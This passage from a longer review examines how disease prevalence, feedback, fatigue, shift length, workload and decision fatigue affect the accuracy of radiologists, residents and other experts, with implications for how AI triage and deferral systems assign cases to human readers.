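The row on blood cells comes from *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), who found this pattern in both experts and novices. A content moderator who judges a series of borderline posts without feedback is in much the same position as Levari's participants, and might remove more harmless posts as violations become rarer. A radiologist has to find a lesion before judging it, so missed cancers are the more likely problem in radiology.

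### Telling people that they miss too much

Few remedies for the low-prevalence effect have worked. Wolfe's team tried seven in 2007, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's effort and expectations instead. Their participants had no medical training. In the first experiment, 60 people looked for cancer in 500 mammograms, 20 of which (4%) contained a cancer. After each block, two groups read invented feedback. One group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, and the other read that they were doing better than average. A third group read no feedback.

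People who thought they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than those without feedback, by 1.6 standard deviations. They also raised more false alarms and took longer to answer "no". Their sensitivity (d′) did not differ, so they missed fewer cancers because they used a looser criterion for answering "yes". Praise had no detectable effect. The criticised group reported the least motivation, which suggests that the criticism changed what people were trying to avoid rather than making them more motivated.

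In a second experiment, participants received invented criticism for both misses and false alarms. False alarms rose, but misses did not fall reliably. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms. In the last experiment, participants who read a passage about the medical importance of the task missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

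Caruso and colleagues describe the false feedback as reversing the low-prevalence effect. Kunar's team did not test anyone at high prevalence, so their results show that misses fell but not how much of the effect remained. Each group had only 20 people, and it is unknown whether professionals would respond to false feedback or keep believing it.

### A hit rate belongs to the expert and the queue

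In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists had a hit rate of 88% in the laboratory and 70% in the clinic on the same 50 cancers. A model with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% would find fewer of these cancers than the radiologists did in the laboratory. It would find more than they did in the clinic, with the same rate of false alarms. A deferral rule trained on the laboratory readings could therefore send radiologists cases that the model was more likely to get right.

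Designers have a practical reason to collect expert answers on sets with many positives, since at a prevalence of 0.5%, a set with 50 cancers needs 10,000 mammograms. But the hit rate measured on a set with many positives describes the expert's work on that set. Prevalence varies greatly between tasks, even within one hospital. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) contrasts screening, where about 0.5% of images might show cancer, with images sent to a radiologist because a first screening looked suspicious, where the share is much higher. Triage can also raise prevalence by removing negative cases.

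The standard deferral rule uses the expert's chance of being right, P(m = y | x). To account for prevalence, it would have to use P(m = y | x, π), where π is the prevalence of targets in the queue. This is still incomplete, because the expert's criterion also depends on feedback and on earlier cases. After the bursts of common targets in Wolfe's 2007 experiment, people kept their looser criterion for a while when targets became rare again. A system that switched an expert between two queues could not assume that the hit rate would change as soon as the queue did.

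## Do radiologists read less accurately late in the day or late in a shift?

Radiologists often do worse on reading tests after a full day or night of work than they do earlier. In routine breast screening, where researchers have followed millions of readings, accuracy changes less over a long session, and the clearest change is a fall in false alarms. In the tests, "late" means the end of a shift of eight or nine hours, whereas in most of the screening studies it means later in an unbroken session of an hour or two.

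### Reading tests before and after work

In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues had 40 readers interpret 60 bone examinations, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. Half the readers were fully qualified (attendings) and half were still training (residents). Thirty of the examinations showed a single fracture, and some of the fractures were very subtle.

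Accuracy, measured as the area under the curve (AUC), fell from 0.885 to 0.852. AUC is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen positive case more suspicious than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader who only becomes more reluctant to report fractures still ranks the cases in the same order, so the fall points to a loss of discriminability. If levels of suspicion are normally distributed and equally spread for positive and negative cases, d′, a measure of discriminability, fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. Missed fractures and extra false alarms contributed equally to the loss, according to HealthExec's *JACR*.

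The difference was only just statistically significant. Krupinski's team suspected that days longer than the eight-hour average would do more harm. Krupinski told AuntMinnie's *Long shifts may reduce radiologists' ability to focus* (2010) that fatigue affected residents more than attendings on many measures, the opposite of what she had expected. She suggested that attendings have learned to notice when they are tired and adjust.

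The team also measured accommodation, the change in the eye's lens that brings near or distant objects into focus. After work, readers focused less accurately, were more short-sighted, and reported more eyestrain and tiredness. Krupinski and colleagues concluded that poorer focus had made their readings less accurate. But Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, note that nobody tested whether the readers with the most strain also lost the most accuracy. Eyestrain and tiredness both increased over the day, so either could explain the lower accuracy. Readers spent no longer on each case in the afternoon, although the team had thought poor focus might slow them down.

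The same group then tested moving images in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (2012), in which 22 attending radiologists and 22 residents searched chest CT scans for a lung nodule. Residents' accuracy fell from 79% before work to 75% after it, while attendings' accuracy did not differ significantly, according to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton. A third test found no effect when 20 radiologists looked for major fractures on CT scans after eight hours of work. Their AUC was 0.945, compared with 0.944 for 20 rested readers from earlier studies. However, the two groups were different people, and scores so close to 1 suggest that the task was too easy to reveal a small loss in accuracy.

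The balance between hits and false alarms also varies. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search* (2017) found that fatigue reduced hits on chest radiographs more than it reduced false alarms.

### After a night shift

The largest decline in these tests came after night work. In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018) tested five attendings and seven residents with 20 bone radiographs per session, 15 of which showed a fracture. One session was at 4 p.m. during a day shift and the other at 8 a.m. after a nine-hour night shift. The order of the sessions varied among readers.

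| | Day shift | After night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found, of 180 | 124 (69%) | 108 (60%) |
| False alarms, of 60 | 4 (7%) | 7 (12%) |
| AUC | 0.926 | 0.806 |
| Average viewing time per case | 24.8 seconds | 35.9 seconds |
| Average time before first looking at the fracture | 11.1 seconds | 14.9 seconds |

Hits fell by nine percentage points and false alarms rose by five. Calculated from these rates, d′ fell from 2.0 to 1.4 and the criterion c barely changed. These values are rough because there were only 4 and 7 false alarms, but they suggest that discriminability fell. AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.863 among attendings and from 0.903 to 0.765 among residents.

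Hanna's team called the afternoon session "not fatigued", although readers had already worked for eight hours. The two sessions therefore differ mainly in sleep loss and time of day, and the result is better evidence about those two factors than about workload.

Tired readers took longer and still did worse. Eye tracking showed that they looked at 60% more points per image, but their gaze rested on the fractures they failed to report for less time after the night shift (0.55 seconds) than during the day shift (0.69 seconds).

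### Errors by hour in hospital records

Studies of hospital records cover real patients and usually count major discrepancies, which are disagreements between a first report and a later review that could matter for the patient. This measure leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and it usually combines missed findings with false alarms.

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) describes an analysis of 2.9 million examinations, also led by Hanna, in which errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into the shift, with a peak between 10 and 12 hours. That average is later than the five hours expected if a radiologist worked a ten-hour shift at an even pace and was equally accurate throughout. These times alone do not show that the error rate rose during a shift, because radiologists may read more cases in some hours than in others, and errors in the eleventh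 hour can come only from long shifts, which may involve different hospitals and patients. Longer shifts and higher volumes of work were both associated with more major discrepancies.

Night work makes a small absolute difference to radiologists' accuracy. Health Imaging's *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams* describes a review of 5.9 million examinations, which found major discrepancies in 0.13% of common studies by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced studies, such as MRI, the rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. The overnight rate for advanced studies was about 50% higher than the daytime rate, a difference of eight major discrepancies per 10,000 examinations.

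Trainees' records show larger differences. Ten residents working long shifts had major discrepancies in about 2% of their reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents* found that the odds of a major discrepancy were 1.94 times as high between the tenth and twelfth hours (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21), after adjusting for the kind of scan, the patient and the number of examinations in the shift. The number of examinations per shift made no detectable difference. Among 32 fellows (qualified doctors in further specialist training) who read 10,090 body CT scans, the error rate was 2% by day and 3% at night, according to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*. Aquino and colleagues cite research in which residents' reports got worse the longer they worked and improved after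 breaks.

Other records show no such pattern. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant increase in errors in the evening or at night. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, the average workload rose by almost half from each shift to the next, but accuracy did not differ significantly between shifts. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where junior radiologists work at most 12 hours and have 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Colleagues corrected slightly fewer reports from the night than from the day, but the difference was not significant, and the night staff also had less to do, with 20 reports an hour compared with 26 during the day.

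### A long batch of mammograms in Norway

Screening data are better for following a reader from case to case, because the images are similar and a computer logs the time of every decision. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) covers 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian programme. Two radiologists score each examination from 1 to 5 for suspicion. A score of 2 or more from either radiologist counts as positive and leads to a discussion about recall. The researchers numbered the cases in each batch, and a batch ended when the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes. They adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists.

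| Position in the batch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 0.37 |

Between the 10th and the 200th case, the hit rate fell by 3.8 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 1.4. These two rates give the criteria in the last column and a nearly constant d′, 2.83 at position 10 and 2.80 at position 200. Norwegian radiologists therefore seem to become more reluctant to call a case positive, with little or no loss of ability. Overall accuracy rose from about 94.8% to 96.2%, even though radiologists missed more cancers, because nearly all the women were healthy.

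The median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150. Backmann's team estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in true positives. They suggested that batches of about 60 to 70 might be suitable, but the figures show no abrupt change at that point.

The data leave out cancers that both radiologists missed, because a missed cancer counted only if the other radiologist had marked the case as positive. Both normally read the women in the same order, so some of those cancers may have come late in both batches, and leaving them out would hide part of a decline in accuracy.

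The other weakness is that some radiologists seem to have heard about suspicious cases from colleagues and opened them first, which could exaggerate the decline in detections. When a "batch" consisted of a single examination, 47.7 readings per 1,000 were true positives, against 4.2 per 1,000 overall. Backmann and colleagues therefore left the first three positions out of the adjusted analysis. But opening suspicious cases first also leaves fewer cancers among the rest, and the lower prevalence could itself make readers more reluctant to call a case positive.

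The same group analysed these readings by time of day in *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) and found that the hit rate gradually declined during the day while specificity rose. In the study of 197 radiologists that Mou and colleagues cite, specificity instead fell by 11 percentage points during the morning, meaning more false alarms.

### The English trial and its million women

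The strongest evidence against a decline comes from CO-OPS, a randomised trial that began in 2012 and involved 46 breast screening centres in England. It tested whether changing the order of cases would help. Two experts read each batch of about 35 women's mammograms. In the control group, both read the batch in the same order. In the intervention group, one expert read it backwards, so the mammograms that one expert read last were the ones the other read first.

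Reversing the reading order did not increase cancer detection, as it should have if readers miss more cancers late in a batch. The odds ratio for detecting cancer was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06), and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton take this as a sign that there was no vigilance decrement.

However, double reading makes the trial a weak test of that claim. Suppose each expert misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, that their misses are independent, and that one positive opinion is enough for recall. If both read in the same order, they jointly miss 1% of the early cancers and 4% of the late ones, or 2.5% on average. If they read in opposite orders, they jointly miss 2% of all cancers. Detection rises only from 97.5% to 98%, a ratio of 1.005, which is well inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial could therefore have failed to detect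 even a doubling of each reader's miss rate. It shows only that reversing the order of short batches brings little benefit.

The individual decisions recorded during the trial are more informative. In practice, many experts read several batches in a row without a break. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, tracked 360 experts as they each read up to 200 women's mammograms after a break of at least 20 minutes. Their data covered more than a million women and, unlike the Norwegian data, included cancers diagnosed from symptoms within three years of screening.

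| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The recall rate fell by 1.4 percentage points, while neither the number of cancers detected nor the hit rate changed significantly. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would mean 28,400 fewer recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that performance improves during a session, and recommended that services let experts read for as long as they choose.

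The researchers checked several other explanations for the fall in recall. Recall also fell among experts who read the batch in reverse, so differences between women early and late in the batch did not explain it. The same pattern appeared when the team compared only sessions above a given length, so it did not arise because fast readers with low recall rates worked the longest sessions. It also remained when the team left out cases that experts had moved to another place in the order.

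The English data show no significant change in cancer detection, but they are compatible with either no decline or one as large as Norway's. For every five additional cases in the English data, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). From position 10 to position 200, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 7%, with an interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. In Norway, true positives fell by 10% over the same positions, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings.

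Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers in both countries may have become stricter, and suggest that Wolfe's model of searches for rare targets also applies to time on task. At the start of the working day, English experts correctly cleared 95.3% of women without cancer in their first 30 cases, and 96.5% once they had passed 90. If an expert with a hit rate of 80% made this change only by becoming stricter, the formulas give a new hit rate of 76%. The true loss could be smaller, because the English experts may have been recalling so many women with minimal signs that becoming stricter mainly reduced recalls of women without cancer.

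In England, the time of day had a small effect, in a different direction from the effect in Norway. Experts were 1.07 times as likely to recall a woman when they read her mammograms between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. as when they read them at other times, and cancer detection did not differ significantly. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that the pattern remained after the researchers excluded experts who never worked in the evening.

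### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the kind of fatigue studied explain some of the conflict between results. A whole day of work, and especially a night without sleep, seems to reduce readers' ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. An hour or two of screening seems mainly to make them less willing to call a case positive. The English and Norwegian data therefore do not show that a radiologist can work for 12 hours without losing accuracy, and the tests after night shifts are a poor guide to how reading changes between the 50th and the 150th mammogram.

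Test sets are another source of conflicting results. In most of the reading tests, at least half the cases were positive. Readers may start with expectations from the clinic and revise them as they go, which would change their criterion for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for changes within single sessions of such tests, including Krupinski's tests with bone X-rays and chest CT. The changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

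| Cases in the session | Change in hit rate | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15* | +8* |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | +7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | +27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | +5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | +3 |

False alarms fell or stayed about the same in every test, as they did in real screening, but hits rose in some tests and fell in others. The 41-point drop on CT is far larger than any change in the clinical data. These readers could not set their own pace, because the computer scrolled through each scan at a fixed speed. The researchers also used only a few case orders, so harder nodules may have come late by chance. None of the original experiments was designed to measure change within a session.

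English screening experts control both their pace and their breaks, which probably protects them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study in which 22 baggage screeners who controlled their own timing showed little decline at low or medium workloads but did decline at high workloads. The number of images per case may also matter. A breast MRI examination contains more images than a mammogram, and *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when a reader's batch contained more than 50 scans.

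The mix of cases in hospitals changes at night, when emergency scans make up more of the work and non-urgent examinations can wait until morning. In the study of ten residents, the odds of a major discrepancy were 5.38 times as high for cross-sectional scans, such as CT, as for other examinations. This difference is much larger than the one between late and earlier hours, so even a modest change in the mix of scans could be mistaken for an effect of fatigue or hide one.

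Night and day shifts also have different staff. Trainees cover the night alone in many hospitals, which can make night work look worse than it is for experienced radiologists. Elsewhere, the people on duty at night have chosen it and may cope with it unusually well. Aquino and colleagues describe a children's radiology service in which reviewers found the fewest errors and other learning points in reports from between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., although radiologists handled the most cases per hour then. Experience also matters within a shift. Residents lost more accuracy than attendings in several tests, and English screening experts have a lot of practice because they must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year.

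The choice of a "fresh" baseline also affects the result, because readers need time to warm up. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) found that recall at one English screening centre was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of at least an hour than in the next ten. In the larger English data set, almost half the fall in recall over 200 cases came in the first 40. Experts started the working day with a recall rate of about 5% but returned from shorter breaks at about 4.7%, so a short break only partly reversed the fall. The first two hours after waking can also be a bad baseline. Radiology Business' *Time awake and hours slept significantly impact less experienced radiologists’ performance* reports that less experienced readers who had been awake for under two hours found far fewer lesions than those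 awake for 8 to 10 hours. A comparison that starts with such readers would show improvement during the day even if fatigue later set in.

Finally, readers who control their own breaks can stop before their accuracy falls. An expert who feels tired after 80 mammograms stops, so the data on the 150th come only from experts who felt able to continue. Comparing sessions of similar length shows that experts who read 150 cases did not start recalling more women, but it cannot show how those who stopped at 80 would have read the next 70. A triage system that assigns a fixed number of cases, or keeps sending them until the shift ends, would make those readers continue.

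## Do long duty hours and long runs of decisions cause errors?

Hospital records of radiologists' errors by hour of shift cannot show that long hours cause errors, because the cases and the staff also change during a shift. Trials that assign work schedules at random avoid much of this problem. The main trials involve resident doctors in the United States, who have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more. First-year residents are called interns.

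### Limits on residents' hours

In March 1984, 18-year-old Libby Zion died in a Manhattan hospital under the care of tired residents. Later proceedings found conflicting evidence about the cause, but *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* describes her death as the tipping point for reform.

| Year | Who acted | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | New York State | About 80 hours a week |
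| 2003 | ACGME | 80 hours a week nationwide, no more than 30 hours in a row, and ten hours off after a 24-hour shift |
| 2011 | ACGME | No more than 16 hours in a row for interns |
| 2017 | ACGME | 24 to 28 hours in a row for all residents, including interns |

In 2008 the National Academy of Medicine recommended that no resident work more than 16 hours without sleep, and that hospitals get the resources to staff the shorter shifts. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits training programmes, adopted the limit only for interns. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* that the new rule came without firm limits on workload or money for more staff.

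Much of the case for limiting duty hours came from tests of people who had not slept. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies with 959 residents and 1,028 other people. After less than 30 hours awake, residents performed nearly one standard deviation worse overall and about 1.5 standard deviations worse on clinical tasks. In a 1971 experiment closer to a radiologist's work, interns made almost twice as many errors reading electrocardiograms after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a night's sleep. However, these tests did not measure patient outcomes, and colleagues may catch a tired doctor's mistakes.

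### Fewer errors with a fourth intern

*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) tested shorter shifts in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, three interns shared the work, and each stayed overnight every third night and was scheduled for up to 34 hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work in shifts of about 16 hours at most. Every intern worked one schedule in each unit, with schedules and units paired at random.

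Doctors followed the interns day and night to record suspected errors. Two other doctors, who did not know the intern's schedule, then judged each one. An error was serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one, so the rate was 36% higher with the long shifts. The difference was largest for diagnostic errors, at 18.6 against 3.3, but those rates are based on only 24 and 3 errors. Rates of preventable injuries to patients did not differ significantly (20.9 against 16.5), but the trial was far too small to settle that question, with an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference.

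The new schedule gave interns nearly an hour more sleep a day and cut their working week by almost 20 hours. It also added a fourth intern and an hour's overlap between shifts for handing over patients. The trial is good evidence that these changes together reduced errors, but not of how much each one contributed. The observers knew which schedule the interns were on, and this may have influenced what they recorded.

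### Two trials of looser rules

The next two trials were much larger and measured patient outcomes instead of errors. FIRST (Flexibility in Duty Hour Requirements for Surgical Trainees) ran from July 2014 to June 2015 in 117 general surgery programmes. Some programmes kept the 2011 rules, while others could ignore the limits on shift length and time off between shifts. The looser rules did not increase the rate of death or serious complications within 30 days of surgery. But most first-year surgical residents spend less than half their time in the operating room, which limits how much their fatigue could affect these outcomes.

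iCOMPARE, which Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019) report in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes during 2015–2016. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, its main outcome was the change in 30-day mortality from the year before the trial. The patients were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. In the flexible programmes, mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5%, as HealthDay (2019) reported.

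This result met the trial's noninferiority test, which allowed the change in mortality to be up to one percentage point worse than under the standard rules. One point is one extra death per 100 patients, or about 8% more deaths, so the trial could have missed a harm that many people would consider serious. The flexible programmes did not meet the test for 30-day readmissions or long hospital stays. Landrigan's team also considers iCOMPARE too small.

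Both trials compared what the rules allowed, and programmes with flexible rules did not have to use the longest shifts. In iCOMPARE, residents' average sleep was noninferior under the flexible rules. If the two groups slept about equally long, similar mortality is weak evidence about the effect of losing sleep. Mortality is also an insensitive measure of one doctor's performance, because colleagues can catch errors before they reach the patient. In the 2004 trial, they caught just over half of the interns' serious errors in time.

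### More errors with shorter shifts

ROSTERS, a trial that Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues reported in 2020, counted errors. It ran from 2013 to 2017 in six paediatric intensive care units, with residents in their second year or later. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours and eight months on one with shifts of at most 16 hours, in random order. Observers followed residents for 72,102 hours.

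| | Long shifts | Short shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours slept per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under four hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| All serious errors in the unit per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

With shorter shifts, the unadjusted error rate rose by 23%, although the researchers had expected it to fall. In the main analysis, which adjusted for hospital and period, the rate was 1.53 times as high with shorter shifts (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). The rate rose at three hospitals, to between 1.51 and 5.90 times its previous level, showed no difference at two, and fell by about three-quarters at one.

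Greater fatigue is an unlikely cause, because residents slept more on the short shifts and did better on tests of alertness. But each resident had 31% more patients on those shifts, whereas in the 2004 trial the fourth intern kept the daily workload constant.

Landrigan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of shift length from that of workload by adjusting for patients per resident. When they treated workload as a continuous number, short shifts appeared to cut errors almost by half (relative risk 0.54, interval 0.35 to 0.85). The relative risk was 0.74 when they divided workload into quarters and 1.32, an apparent increase in errors, when they divided it into thirds. Such instability is expected because there were only twelve workload values, one average for each hospital on each schedule, and workload tended to rise when shifts became shorter. A hospital therefore cannot use the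 adjusted results to predict how short shifts would affect errors if workload stayed the same.

A simpler comparison between hospitals also suggests that workload contributed to errors. Errors rose at the three hospitals that already had the most patients per resident and fell at the one that had the fewest. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and with six hospitals, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

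Errors that did not involve residents also increased, from about 53 per 1,000 patient-days with long shifts to 84 with short ones, calculated by subtracting the residents' errors from the unit totals. In the 2004 trial, the corresponding rate hardly changed. Busier residents may have left more work or less time for their colleagues. The observers, who knew the schedule, may also have recorded more errors when shifts were short.

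Cutting hours raises workload unless a hospital adds staff or treats fewer patients. If the same doctors each work 10% fewer hours for the same number of patients, each doctor on duty has on average 11% more patients. In ROSTERS, weekly hours fell by about 10% but patients per resident rose by nearly three times as much, so how hospitals arranged their rosters probably contributed too. A screening service that shortened radiologists' shifts would face the same problem unless it also hired more readers or capped referrals.

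### The cost of handing over patients

Shorter shifts also mean that more doctors take over patients they do not know. Two older studies, which Landrigan and colleagues discussed in 2004, suggest that this affects patient safety. In one hospital, a new schedule reduced residents' hours and the time they spent covering colleagues' unfamiliar patients, and errors fell. After New York State limited hours, residents covered more of each other's patients, and complications increased. Both studies compared periods before and after a change, so other changes over time could explain the results.

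The trials do not support handovers as the main cause of errors. In ROSTERS, the number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six hospitals, but safety became worse at only three. In the 2004 trial, handovers increased and errors fell, even though interns never fully adopted the written handover template and those on night duty were often unaware of important details about patients the day intern had admitted. ROSTERS did not measure handover quality well enough to rule out an effect at particular hospitals.

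A radiologist who has finished reading a mammogram has little to hand over to the next shift. Shorter shifts may therefore cause fewer handover problems for a queue of self-contained cases than they do in intensive care, but they still affect workload.

### Radiology residents after night-float shifts

Many hospitals responded to the limits with night float, in which a resident works several nights in a row instead of staying on after a day's work. In *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents*, Flink, Hobohm and colleagues (2024) gave 23 residents at the University of Cincinnati six short computer tests after day shifts and after night shifts.

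Residents did worse on two of the six tests after night shifts. They responded more slowly on a test that required reacting to a target and ignoring distractors, and they correctly answered fewer reasoning questions about the positions of shapes. Each difference had a p-value of 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for running six tests. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the shifts, the slower responses were no longer significant. The reasoning result remained, and residents did better on a memory test after night shifts.

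The night shifts were also longer (11.9 hours against 9.5), and residents read 78 studies per shift instead of 29, more than twice as many per hour. With so few participants, the adjustment cannot reliably separate the effects of night work from those of workload. Sleepiness is higher on day shifts in the paper's results but higher on night shifts in its discussion. None of the tests involved reading images, so the study provides at most weak evidence that night float reduces diagnostic accuracy.

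### Parole hearings, antibiotics and forecasts

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is itself tiring, so people decide worse after a long run of them. They supposedly fall back on easy or safe choices. If this is true, a well-rested expert could get worse within a few hours just from deciding many cases.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study of parole decisions in Israel by Danziger and colleagues. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* recounts that prisoners had a much better chance of parole early in the day, and that the chance recovered after lunch. The researchers suggested that mentally tired judges chose the safer option of keeping the prisoner in jail. Their argument depended on the order of cases being more or less random.

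Critics replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they were less likely to get parole at any time of day. Scheduling could also produce the fall in parole grants before breaks, because favourable decisions took longer. If a refusal takes five minutes and a grant takes ten, a judge with seven minutes left before lunch has time only for a refusal. If the judge can roughly tell from the file which is likely, the last cases before lunch will mostly be refusals, even if the judge is not tired.

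*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that most critics think the original study overestimated the effect. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have produced conflicting results.

Linder and colleagues found in 2014 that primary care doctors prescribed antibiotics more often as their shifts went on. A prescription can satisfy a patient and end the visit quickly, so a doctor who is behind schedule has a reason to prescribe even with unimpaired judgement. Patients who come late may also differ from those who come early. The higher prescribing rate could instead reflect a lower threshold for treatment, even if doctors could still tell who needed the drug as well as before.

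Financial forecasts are useful evidence because their accuracy can be checked later. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which were less accurate when an analyst had already issued many that day. But analysts can choose which companies to cover first, so the later forecasts may have been harder or less important to them.

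### Tired and fresh nurses on the same telephone line

Andersson's team argues that researchers who choose their measures after seeing the data can interpret almost any change over a day as decision fatigue. To prevent this, the team fixed its hypotheses and analysis before it had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on Sweden's medical advice line. The nurses use a five-point scale to rate how urgently a caller needs to be seen.

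In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and the line assigns calls to them more or less at random. On average, the morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and taken 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken four. A second test compared calls just before a break with calls just after it. The team predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and would more often choose the rating they usually gave to each type of call.

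| Predicted effect of fatigue | End of shift compared with start | Before a break compared with after |
|---|---|---|
| Higher urgency (difference in standard deviations) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |
| Usual rating more often (odds ratio) | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true effect. None of the four results clearly supports decision fatigue. Andersson and colleagues also report that in every test the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect of fatigue as under the predicted effect.

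That ratio, called a Bayes factor, overstates the evidence in at least one case. It depends on how large an effect the analysis treats as plausible in advance. For urgency, the stated range of plausible effects had a standard deviation of ten points on a scale only four points wide, and a small real effect fits such a wide range badly. If the range instead matches the effect the team wanted to be able to detect (0.2 standard deviations), an approximate calculation for urgency at the end of a shift gives a ratio close to 1, which favours neither side.

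The intervals suggest that six more hours of work and 21 more calls raised urgency by at most about a seventh of a point. The main tests used fewer than 10,000 of the calls, but that was enough data to make a large effect unlikely.

The same data contain a pattern that could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson's team thinks this is probably because different patients call at different hours, partly due to ordinary clinics closing.

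The study did not measure whether the ratings were correct, so nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. They also had decision-support software and regular breaks, and averaged only 21 calls in a typical shift. A radiologist who reads 200 mammograms makes far more decisions, and most of them are the same.

### How strong is the causal evidence?

| Possible cause | Best evidence | Strength |
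|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Tests after a night awake, and the 2004 trial | Strong for poorer test performance, moderate for serious errors, not shown for deaths |
| Long shifts and weeks | FIRST and iCOMPARE | Weak for any effect apart from lost sleep |
| Workload at one time | Differences between hospitals in ROSTERS | Plausible, but no trial here assigned workload at random |
| Number of decisions | Overlapping shifts of Swedish nurses | Weak, and a large effect on urgency ratings is unlikely |

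Surveys link long weeks to errors more clearly than the trials do. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* describes a study that followed more than 4,800 senior residents over eight years. Those who worked over 48 hours a week reported more medical errors, and the risk doubled above 60 hours. But the residents reported their own errors, and those with longer weeks probably also slept less and saw more patients.

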